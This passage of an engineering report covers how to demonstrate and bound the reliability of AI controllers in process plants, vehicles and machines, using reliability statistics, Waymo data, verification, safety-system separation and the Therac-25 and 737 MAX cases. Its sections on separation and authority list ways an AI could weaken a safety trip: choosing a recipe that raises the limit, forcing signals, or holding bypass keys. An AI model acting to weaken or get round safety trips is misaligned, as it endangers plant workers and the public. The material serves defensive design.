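Butler and Finelli calculated this limit at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for an aircraft computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the computer makes ten decisions a second, the chance of error per decision must be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one machine, or 114 years with 10,000 machines.

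Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to extrapolate how much software improves when each bug is fixed as it appears. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over the first six bugs. Even if that trend continued indefinitely, finding the last bug that mattered would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why debugging improves reliability more and more slowly. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and those that remain cause failures ever more rarely. In a military-style command and control system they examined, increasing testing nearly twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and only another long run without failures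 would rule that out.

They also derived a rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a program: after t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is 50%. By this rule, four years without a failure at Yokkaichi give a 50% chance of four more. Anyone who expects a much longer run needs other grounds, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the system.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to cars. The US then had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it did no worse. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night.

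### What driverless fleets have shown

Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure "just silly" on a mailing list in December 2025, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A large fleet can produce the evidence, but only by exposing the public to the cars before that evidence exists.

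By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. Waymo still considers this too few miles to compare death rates, but the results are clear for more common events. Its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death, than average human drivers in the same areas.

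These are the company's own figures, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The institute could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their mileage.

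Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about one per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is one every four million hours, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which roughly corresponds to SIL 2. This rate leaves out the many errors that cause no crash, but it includes some crashes that were another driver's fault. Collecting this evidence took thousands of cars and several years, and a chemical company with a dozen reactors cannot collect evidence nearly as fast.

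### Changed conditions, retraining and feedback

The 3/p rule assumes that conditions in service will resemble those in the test. Engineers call it distribution shift when conditions in service differ from those in training or testing. Waymo's safety figures cover only surface streets, because the company had driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. The figures therefore provided no evidence about safety on freeways, where the problems occurred.

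Even a long test may include very little time in the condition that matters. Suppose a group of identical reactors runs for 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and 3,000 of those hours, or one percent, fall during heatwaves. The full record supports a failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, but the heatwave record supports only a rate below one per 1,000 hours. If the climate warms or the plant moves production to the summer, the second figure becomes the relevant one.

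Retraining raises a different problem, because the retrained model is strictly a new controller with no track record. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's constantly changing software makes its mileage hard to interpret. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because, it argues, dividing them would leave too little data for each. It also says it assesses every release separately before using it. Pooling is reasonable for judging the programme's overall effect on road safety, but it cannot show whether the latest release is worse than the previous one.

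Waymo's freeway service illustrates the risk. After incidents in May, the company took corrective action and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. According to Sataua, California's regulators found that the cars kept entering active construction zones. A further difficulty is that retraining a neural network adjusts many of its internal numbers at once, so a correction for one situation can alter its behaviour in others that it used to handle well.

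Feedback loops also weaken the evidence, because a controller's commands determine which conditions it meets next. Suppose a small error makes the reactor slightly warmer than any state in the training data. The AI's estimates are poorer there, so its next command is worse, and the temperature moves even further from the training data. A test on recorded data would miss this, because the recordings contain the temperatures that followed the old controller's commands, and the new controller's commands would have produced different ones.

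The same loop leaves gaps in the retraining data, as with the AI that stays below 85 °C. Good protection makes this worse, because each time an operator or the temperature switch stops a dangerous command, the plant's records show a vessel that stayed cool. Unless engineers label these interventions as failures of the AI, the next version will learn from records in which the dangerous commands appear harmless.

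Strigini accepts that the assumption of unchanged conditions is usually wrong, but defends the calculation because it gives the best case. A claim that fails even under that assumption is certainly too optimistic.

### Simulation and stress tests

A simulator can supply experience much faster than a plant, especially for a controller that acts slowly. The AI at Darmstadt chooses its settings every three minutes, so the 30 million hours needed for a rate of 10⁻⁷ contain 600 million decisions. If a computer could test ten decisions a second, 100 computers would finish in a week. Butler and Finelli noticed this exception in 1993 but thought it would be of little use for aircraft, whose computers must act many times a second.

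The simulator then becomes the weak point. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but that confidence now depends on whether the test equipment can be trusted, including to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If there is a one percent chance that a reactor simulator omits something that would lead to a burst, a billion simulated hours will not remove that doubt. The concern is practical, since the Darmstadt AI did markedly worse on the real network than in simulation.

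Simulation is more useful for staging events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each human driver with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. For the reactor, engineers could simulate a cooling valve jamming on the hottest day of the year while a thermometer reads low.

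Such stress tests are good at finding faults, but they do not directly measure how often faults will occur. If the AI fails in one percent of simulated valve jams, and a valve jams once in every 1,000 batches, the AI will fail for this reason about once in 100,000 batches. This figure is only as accurate as the estimate of how often valves jam, and the calculation leaves out any combination of conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

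Stress tests also prove less about software than about steel. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five, so a builder can test it at twice the expected load and be confident about lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out in their 1993 paper that software lacks this continuity. An AI may respond correctly at 90 °C and 100 °C but wrongly at 96 °C. Adding random noise to its readings may not expose the error, and an attacker who crafts the readings may find it.

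### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification is meant to close such gaps by proving a statement about every input in a range instead of testing a few. For example, an engineer might want to prove that the network commands the feed to shut whenever the measured temperature is between 95 and 110 °C.

A typical network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the neuron is "on" and outputs the total; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. For any given combination of "on" and "off" neurons, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to check. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one at a time.

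Tools therefore calculate the range of values each neuron can take and divide the problem into cases only where they must. Ranges are quick to calculate but can be too wide. Suppose two neurons both output the temperature and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but a tool that tracks only the ranges will calculate a range of −15 to 15. The excess width can grow over many layers until the tool can't prove anything.

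In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Later tools have handled image-recognition networks with millions of weights, but mostly to prove narrow properties, such as that a very small change to a particular picture does not change the network's answer. A controller for a few valves can be small enough for these methods, but large language models have billions of weights. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying such models still faces severe problems of scale, and that it is often unclear what to prove.

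A proof also covers only what is written into it. If the thermometer reads ten degrees low, the network may shut the feed at a measured 95 °C, as proved, while the contents are at 105 °C. To prove that the reactor never overheats, engineers would need to combine the network with equations for the reactor and follow both through many steps. The result would depend on those equations being right.

A temperature switch is still the better choice for a rule this simple, and it keeps working after someone retrains the network. Verifying the network itself is most valuable for behaviour that no simple device can enforce.

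### Claims at moderate levels

The pessimistic results assume that a tester knows nothing except that the system has not failed. In practice, engineers would design an AI carefully and test it before putting it in charge of a reactor. Bayesian statistics can account for this by starting with an initial degree of confidence and updating it as operating hours accumulate. A conservative version makes the least favourable assumptions about whatever the engineers do not know.

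Suppose that, before the reactor AI starts work, its engineers can justify 90 percent confidence that it will fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours. For the remaining 10 percent, they assume a rate just above 10⁻⁵ per hour, the value hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After t hours without a dangerous failure, their confidence that the rate is no worse than 10⁻⁵ is

0.9·e^(−t/1,000,000) / (0.9·e^(−t/1,000,000) + 0.1·e^(−t/100,000))

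This reaches 95 percent confidence after about 83,000 hours, compared with 300,000 under the 3/p rule. Ten identical reactors could together run for 83,000 hours in a year.

The saving depends on the 90 percent figure. If the engineers can justify only 50 percent, they need 327,000 hours and save nothing. Strigini, who helped to develop this approach, says that confidence after a period of safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". That initial figure is hard to justify for an AI model because there are few records of how similar models have performed in similar plants.

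The approach can still support useful claims if used with care. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini also wrote in 2011 that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. How much engineers can claim depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it. But the method still cannot practically support the strictest claims, since showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour with the same 90 percent starting confidence would take over 900 reactor-years.

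### Asking less of the AI

Designers can respond by lowering the reliability they need from the AI. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft computers, proposes that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend surrounding a large AI model with components whose correct behaviour engineers can specify and check, and not letting the model control equipment directly.

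The reactor's separate temperature switch lowers the reliability that the owner must demonstrate for the AI. Without the switch, the owner might have to show that the AI gives a dangerous command less than once in ten million hours, which is not feasible. With a reliable switch, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one dangerous command in eleven years, might be acceptable, and a small group of reactors can provide evidence for that within a few years. Supporting a SIL 2 claim for the switch takes 300 successful tests, which a technician can complete in 25 hours if each simulated overheating takes five minutes. The tests would have to be realistic, and the switch would need regular checks for wear, but retraining the AI would not invalidate the switch's test record.

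## How are safety functions kept separate from the AI?

A reliable temperature switch lowers the demands on the AI only if the switch works regardless of what the AI does. Process plants ensure this with a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and actuators that is separate from the normal control system and brings the process to a safe state.

### The reactor's trip, step by step

The AI reads one thermometer and adjusts the feed, heater and cooling through the plant's ordinary control system. The safety system has its own thermometer, wired separately to a small dedicated computer called a logic solver. The logic solver's main rule is to trip the reactor at 95 °C.

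A trip closes a second valve on the feed pipe, cuts the heater's electricity at a second switch and opens a second cooling valve. The AI cannot undo any of this. The two feed valves are in series, so nothing flows through the pipe unless both are open. The second cooling valve is on a pipe that bypasses the AI's valve, so water flows even if the AI keeps its valve closed.

Springs push the safety system's valves towards their safe positions and electricity holds the valves against the springs, so a power cut also trips the reactor. The cooling pump is an exception because it needs electricity to run. For equipment like this, the first edition of IEC 61511, the main safety standard for process plants, requires a backup supply and a way to detect that power has failed (IEC, 2003). The standard also normally requires that the reactor stay in its safe state until someone resets the system, and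 that there be an emergency button that works without the logic solver.

The trip temperature comes from the heat balance. At normal flow, the cooling removes 2 kilowatts for each degree of difference between the contents and the water. Suppose full flow removes 6 kilowatts per degree. At 95 °C the reaction gives off about 280 kilowatts and full cooling removes 390, so the contents cool down. Above about 101 °C the reaction gives off more heat than full cooling can remove.

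The trip must therefore finish acting before the contents reach 101 °C, even if the AI has given the worst possible commands. Suppose the AI has shut off the cooling and turned on a 100-kilowatt heater, and the contents take 10 megajoules to warm by one degree. They will go from 95 to 101 °C in a little over two minutes, and a slow thermometer could delay the trip for much of that time.

These figures assume a normal amount of unreacted material. If the AI has let twice as much accumulate, the reaction gives off about 570 kilowatts at 95 °C and the trip comes too late. A trip can therefore be completely separate from the AI and still miss a way the AI can cause an accident. The safety system could have a second rule that shuts the feed whenever the contents are too cool to react promptly, since that is when material accumulates. IEC 61511 requires designers to write down what they assume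 will trigger each safety function, which is harder when an AI operates valves in ways nobody had thought of, as the one at Yokkaichi does.

### What the AI must not be able to do

IEC 61511 lets the control and safety systems exchange data if this does not compromise safety. The safest arrangement is one-way, so that the AI can read the safety system's thermometer but cannot send anything back. For AI outside the plant's network, CISA similarly recommends that the plant send data out without giving the AI standing access to the plant. An AI that runs a reactor needs to send commands to the control system, but never to the safety system.

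Operators' screens must not be able to change the safety system's program, but a trip limit can still be changed indirectly. In plants that make products in batches, the safety system may have a different limit for each recipe, and the standard allows operators to select the recipe from an ordinary screen. An AI that chooses recipes could then raise the limit from 95 to 110 °C by choosing the wrong one. Someone could also raise the limit in effect by remotely rescaling a "smart" thermometer so that it reads low. IEC requires write protection on such sensors unless a safety review allows otherwise.

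The AI must not be able to delay the trip either. Some plants give normal control the first chance to recover. Ed Marszal, a member of the US committee for the standard, gives the example of an industrial furnace in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. When too little liquid flows through the furnace's tubes, the control system turns the flame down, and the trip waits before putting it out because a restart is slow and expensive. This is reasonable if the tubes can survive the wait and the safety system times it with its own clock. It would be dangerous if the trip waited for the control system to report that it had failed.

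Technicians sometimes have to bypass a trip to test it. The standard requires a key or password for the bypass and some way of alerting the operator. An AI that helps with maintenance should not hold that key or password. It also should not be able to "force" a signal, which means making the logic solver use a typed-in value instead of a real reading.

Finally, the AI must not be able to cut off the trip's data. If the safety system took its temperature reading from the AI's database, a value frozen at 80 °C would make the reactor look stable whatever its real temperature. The trip's thermometer therefore has its own wires, and the logic solver should trip if the signal is missing.

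Even with these safeguards, the AI influences how often the trip activates. If it saves energy by running the reactor just below 95 °C, small disturbances will cause frequent trips. Staff who keep losing batches may be tempted to raise the limit or to leave the bypass on.

### Hidden links

Engineers once built control and safety systems from different suppliers' equipment, with nothing connecting them. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), industry guidance from the 61508 Association, describes how the two have since been connected or combined. Some plants add a simple data link. "Integrated" designs keep separate logic solvers but put both systems on one network, sometimes with a shared engineering workstation for writing and loading the programs. "Common" designs use one logic solver for both jobs. In 2017, integrated designs were already spreading, but common ones were still rare. All of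 these designs come with independent certificates to IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, so an owner cannot tell from a certificate how separate the systems are in a particular installation.

A shared workstation can undo most of the separation. The two logic solvers may have their own cabinets, wires and valves, but whoever controls the workstation can rewrite both programs, so a single person or piece of software could cause a vessel to burst. The attackers behind the Triton malware reached a safety system through its workstation in 2017. A maintenance account that works on both systems creates the same problem, as does an AI coding assistant with permission to load programs. The 61508 Association notes that a shared workstation would normally have access protection, but it describes this as preventing "inadvertent changes", which is a weaker requirement than stopping an attacker.

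If the AI and the safety trip share a sensor, one fault can both create a danger and disable the protection against it. For example, if both use the same thermometer and it sticks at 80 °C, the AI keeps heating and the trip never acts. The same applies to a shared feed valve that jams open. IEC 61511 permits such sharing only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

Separate devices can also fail for the same reason. Two thermometers of the same make, side by side in the vessel, may collect the same insulating crust. IEC asks designers to consider whether the material that plugs a sensor could also plug a relief valve, a mechanical valve that opens under pressure. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends using different types of technology, such as relief valves, along with physical separation and independent utilities.

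When one supplier provides both the control system and the safety system, the same team may design, alter and maintain them, and so carry the same misunderstanding into both. The 61508 Association prefers separate engineers, documents and test procedures for each system. If both teams use the same AI model to write their programs, they lose some of the benefit of being separate.

The most tempting link between the AI and the safety system is to have the safety system shut the feed when the AI's estimate of unreacted material gets too high. The AI would then be part of the safety function, and an error in its estimate could both cause unreacted material to accumulate and hide the accumulation.

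### Why normal control earns little credit as protection

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 let owners either design the control system to the same standard as a safety system, which is expensive, or keep it separate and independent enough that its failures do not compromise the safety system. Nearly all choose separation. It also makes later changes less work, because owners change normal control much more often than they change safety systems.

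Under IEC 61511, an owner who chooses separation may not assume that the control system has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. Kenexis calls this perhaps the most argued-over sentence in the standard. Anyone who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming a SIL 1 safety function and has to build the controller as one. So a provider with good evidence that its AI fails only once in a million hours could not use that evidence in the plant's risk analysis without meeting the rest of the standard. Few AI controllers, though, have anything like the 300,000 failure-free hours needed to support even a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

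The control system can also count as protection, but only a little. For example, the AI's computer might have an ordinary program that cuts the heat at 90 °C, which prevents many trips. The 2003 edition limits the credit for such a program to a risk reduction factor of less than ten, and Marszal says the current edition allows exactly ten. The owner must assume that the program fails at least once in every ten times it has to act.

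Even this credit disappears if the control system caused the problem. Marszal points out that if a failed sensor caused the low flow, nobody can expect that sensor to recover in time to detect the problem. The program at 90 °C may earn credit when a cooling pump fails, but it should earn none when the AI's own computer has frozen. A handbook table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) has the same condition. Marszal also warns against counting a standby control computer as redundancy. It helps if the first computer burns out, but if it runs the same program, it will repeat the same mistake.

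### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing separate protection is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, found that the machine, of which only eleven were in use, massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-20, the predecessor of the Therac-25, had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that could stop it. For the Therac-25, AECL gave more of this work to the software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protections. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, with no justification.

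In March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The software could miss part of a correction made during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a reading that suggested the dose had been too small. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient, who should have received 180 rads, may have received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. The same error occurred in Tyler in April, and that patient also died.

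AECL's engineers had tested the machine after the first accident and found nothing. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out with the operator that typing speed mattered.

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 offer a rare comparison of the same software error with and without separate protection. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week whenever new students began to use it. Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced this to unusual ways of editing the settings. The machine's independent circuits had kept the beam off each time, and nobody was hurt. On the Therac-25, which lacked such circuits, the error led to deaths.

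Correcting faults one at a time did not make the Therac-25 safe. After an accident in Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, modified the machine and claimed it was at least 100,000 times safer, but overdoses continued. The eventual changes included a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after one dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner describe this circuit as an independent protection against many kinds of hardware and software failure. They want such protection because in complex software "there will always be another bug".

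Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reported that designers were still replacing hardware backups with software, or keeping the hardware but letting software control it. She also argues that nearly all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors like the one in Tyler. A separate trip helps against both kinds of error because it responds to the temperature or radiation itself, whatever the cause. However, a simple circuit that can stop a dose a hundred times too large cannot detect that a dose is 20 percent too large for a particular patient.

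### Can an AI be the safety function?

Some people want AI inside safety functions because simple devices are limited. In a busy warehouse, for example, a light beam can stop a robot whenever something crosses the beam, but it cannot distinguish a person from a pallet. If pallets pass all day, the robot will hardly move, and someone will eventually switch off the beam. A camera with a learned model can look for people in the cluttered scene, a task nobody knows how to write as a set of simple rules.

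Opponents reply that learned components cannot meet the standards. Safety engineers distinguish random failures, such as a worn relay, from systematic ones, such as a wrong line of code, which recur whenever the same conditions arise. They control systematic failures by writing a precise specification and checking each stage of the design against it. A model that detects people has no complete specification, because it learns its behaviour from examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft of a technical report known as TR 5469, adds that a model may come to favour common cases over rare but critical ones. Some standards forbid AI in certain roles. The first edition of IEC 61511 bars it from general-purpose logic solvers that a plant wants to use at SIL 2 based on their past service.

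How much proof an AI safety function needs depends largely on what the AI's output can do. Suppose a camera at the reactor can trigger a trip when it sees vapour leaking, while the temperature trip stays in place. This use needs fairly little proof. False alarms would interrupt production, but if the camera misses a leak, the plant is no worse off than without it, provided that nobody has come to rely on it. The warehouse robot, however, moves only while its camera finds nobody, so a single missed person can be fatal. That camera could need a great deal of proof, because people may cross the robot's path many times a day. It would then count as operating continuously, and a SIL 2 claim would take about 340 years of failure-free running, in conditions that include every kind of clutter the robot will meet.

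TR 5469, which ISO/IEC published in January 2024, offers a way to sort such cases. It gives each use of AI a level according to its role:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make its decisions | Decides when to trip |
| A2 | In the safety system, without making its decisions | Checks the trip's thermometer for wear |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | Writes the trip's program |
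| B2 | Helps with development, with no automatic decisions | Suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Runs the reactor, and so affects how often it trips |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Forecasts next month's steam bill |

A separate scale classifies the technology. Engineers can use existing safety standards to develop and check a Class I system fully and a Class II system partly. They cannot develop and check a Class III system with existing techniques. A small model based on well-understood physics might be Class I, but a large image-recognition network is much harder to place there.

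The reactor AI seems to belong at level C even if it is perfectly separated from the safety functions, because ISO/IEC gives a change in the demand on a safety system as an example of that level. A recent proposal shows how easy it is to overlook this effect on demand. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI designed to help people who load compressed hydrogen onto ships. If hydrogen leaks, one model estimates the leak rate and another forecasts how the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty. Operators can then act before the gas becomes flammable. If they don't, an emergency shutdown with conventional logic stops the transfer.

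Flehmig and colleagues place their AI at level D, but its purpose is to make emergency shutdowns rarer, which sounds more like level C. In their design, the AI and the shutdown use the same sensors, so a sensor that reads low could delay both the forecast and the shutdown. The shutdown does not depend on the AI, which is the most important kind of separation. In tests on laboratory data, the average error of the concentration forecasts was a little under twice the sensors' margin of error. The experiments took place in an open-ended channel, not in a ship.

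Proposals for using language models also keep the safety system separate. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) let a model suggest how to recover from faults, and their test cases include a simulated stirred reactor. The model has no authority to carry out its suggestions and remains subordinate to the interlocks and the safety instrumented system.

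TR 5469 gives advice but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the first part will cover AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI, and the use of AI to develop either. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft in October. For now, a company that wants an AI to decide when to trip a reactor has to persuade an assessor without a finished standard to follow.

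## How much authority should one controller have?

A safety system can prevent an accident only if it acts faster than the danger grows. How fast the danger grows depends partly on the AI's authority. To test whether the AI has too much authority, a designer can assume it gives the worst commands it can, then work out what happens before something else stops it. The result is the same whether the cause is a fault, a badly designed reward or an attacker, so the designer does not need to know how accurate the AI is.

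### What to limit

| Limit on | Example at the reactor | What it helps against | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The heater never exceeds half power | A single extreme command | A moderate command lasts too long |
| Rate of change | The temperature target moves by at most 1 °C a minute | Jumps that leave no time to react | The target drifts slowly to a dangerous value |
| Total energy or material | The feed tank holds only 20 kilograms | Build-up from many small commands | Material already in the vessel reacts |
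| Duration | Each "heater on" command lapses after 30 seconds | A frozen controller | The controller keeps renewing the command |
| Reach | The AI commands the feed but not the cooling | Dangerous combinations of commands | One actuator does the harm alone |

Limits on totals are the easiest to forget, and they may matter most for this reactor. Suppose each kilogram of feed releases 5 megajoules when it reacts, and warming the reactor's contents by 1 °C takes 10 megajoules. If 200 kilograms accumulate and react all at once, the contents warm by 100 °C. If the AI can draw only on a 20-kilogram tank, and an operator refills it only after checking that the last load has reacted, the same mistake warms the contents by 10 °C.

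Limits set for one actuator at a time can miss dangerous combinations. For example, a fast feed combined with weak cooling may be harmful even if each is harmless on its own. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) notes that many industrial processes are harder to analyse because they have several inputs and outputs that affect one another. It traces hazards to the relationship between the state of the process, the effect of the actuators and the strength of whatever contains the material. A designer who cannot reduce the AI's authority over a heater can therefore sometimes use a stronger vessel instead.

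### Where to put the limit

The easiest place to put a limit is in the AI's own program, where one line of code can cap every heater command at 50 percent. This guards against the model's mistakes, but an attacker who takes over the AI's computer can delete the line. A limit in a lower-level controller, such as the PLC that drives the heater, still works after such an attack as long as the AI's computer cannot change the PLC's program or settings.

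A fixed cap in the programmable logic controller (PLC) protects against false readings because it does not depend on any reading, but it fails if an attacker rewrites the PLC's program or sends commands straight to the heater. A heater too small to do harm gives protection in all of these cases, and so does a mechanical stop that keeps the feed valve from opening more than halfway.

In February 2021 someone used the control software of a US drinking water plant to raise the dose of sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical. Staff noticed immediately and corrected it. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* blames unidentified intruders, but adds that the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Its proposed remedy would work whether or not there was one. A plant can size its chemical pump and reservoir, and gear its valves, so that nobody who controls the pump can make the water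 dangerous. CISA recommends this particularly for small utilities with little cybersecurity expertise, because they only have to work out the worst case. Idaho National Laboratory calls such measures "engineered controls" and distinguishes them from protections for the digital layer alone.

Hardware limits are hard to adjust when the plant's needs change. They can also disappear unnoticed. Ten years after installation, a technician may replace a small pump with a larger one without knowing that the small size was a safety measure.

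### How a limit changes the trip temperature

Suppose the plant switches the reactor to a product that needs much hotter conditions but gives off almost no heat of its own, and fits a far stronger heater. The main danger is now the heater. Damage begins at 200 °C, and the safety system needs 4 minutes to stop a rise, counting the delay in the thermometer and the heat still stored in the heater. If the AI can raise the temperature by r degrees a minute and the safety system needs t minutes, the trip temperature must satisfy

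T(trip) ≤ T(damage) − r·t

At full power the heater adds 10 °C a minute, so the trip must be set at or below 200 − 10 × 4 = 160 °C. If something caps the heating at 5 °C a minute, the trip can be set as high as 180 °C. A real design would also subtract a margin for thermometer error.

The cap on heating must hold even if the AI is compromised. If the cap exists only in the AI's program and an attacker removes it, a trip set at 180 °C lets the contents reach 220 °C. The trip temperature should therefore be based on the fastest heating the AI could cause by any means. The heater's physical power, or a cap in a device the AI cannot alter, usually sets that limit.

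The cap also makes the reactor slower to warm up. Going from 20 °C to 150 °C takes 13 minutes at full power and 26 with the cap, so at eight batches a day the plant loses about an hour and three-quarters. But the cap allows a higher trip temperature, so an AI that stays 10 °C below the trip can run the reactor at 170 °C instead of 150 °C. If the reaction takes an hour at 150 °C and doubles in speed for every ten degrees, it takes 15 minutes at 170 °C. Including the warm-up, a batch then takes 45 minutes with the cap and 73 without it. If the product spoils above 150 °C, however, the cap only slows production.

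The owner could instead pay for a safety system that acts in 2 minutes, which would allow a trip at 180 °C with full heating. A very small heater might remove the need for the calculation. If the vessel loses 0.2 kilowatts for each degree it is hotter than a 20 °C room, a 30-kilowatt heater can never take it above 170 °C, but warming the vessel would take hours.

The same trade-off applies to moving machines. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 metres a second. It needs 0.95 metres to stop, including its reaction time and a safety margin, but because of an obstruction it can reliably see only 0.8 metres of clear path. With Or's figures, a robot capped at 1 metre a second would need 0.76 metres to stop.

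### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX followed a large increase in the authority of one controller, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was a conventional program, not an AI. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, when the wings are about to lose lift, these engines made the pilot's control column feel lighter than the rules allowed. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

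According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the majority's staff, MCAS could at first move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. It acted only at higher speeds, and only when both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. A larger movement made sense because control surfaces have less effect at low speed and must move further to make the same correction, as the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains.

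The change quadrupled the authority of MCAS, which used only one of each MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. MCAS could also act repeatedly. If the pilots corrected the stabilizer with an electric switch, MCAS reset when they released the switch and pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor still read high. Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount, whatever its position at the time, so the 2.5-degree limit applied to each command but not to the total.

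On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, which had a miscalibrated sensor, crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had activated more than 20 times. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes four false MCAS activations on that flight, which the crew eventually could not counter with either the control column or the electric switches.

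People at Boeing had noticed parts of the problem. In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, compared with about four seconds for a typical response in Boeing's tests, and found the result "catastrophic". In December 2015, someone at the company asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, an engineer wrote that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabilizer far out of position, but did not think this was a safety issue.

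Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had classified a false activation of MCAS as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Because of this rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. An international panel of regulators, JATR (2019), asked whether poor communication had helped hide the risks as MCAS grew from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The House Transportation Committee adds that some certification documents never described the expansion. An increase in a controller's authority should prompt a new safety analysis, even if most of its code stays the same.

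Boeing had already built a more limited MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could also switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

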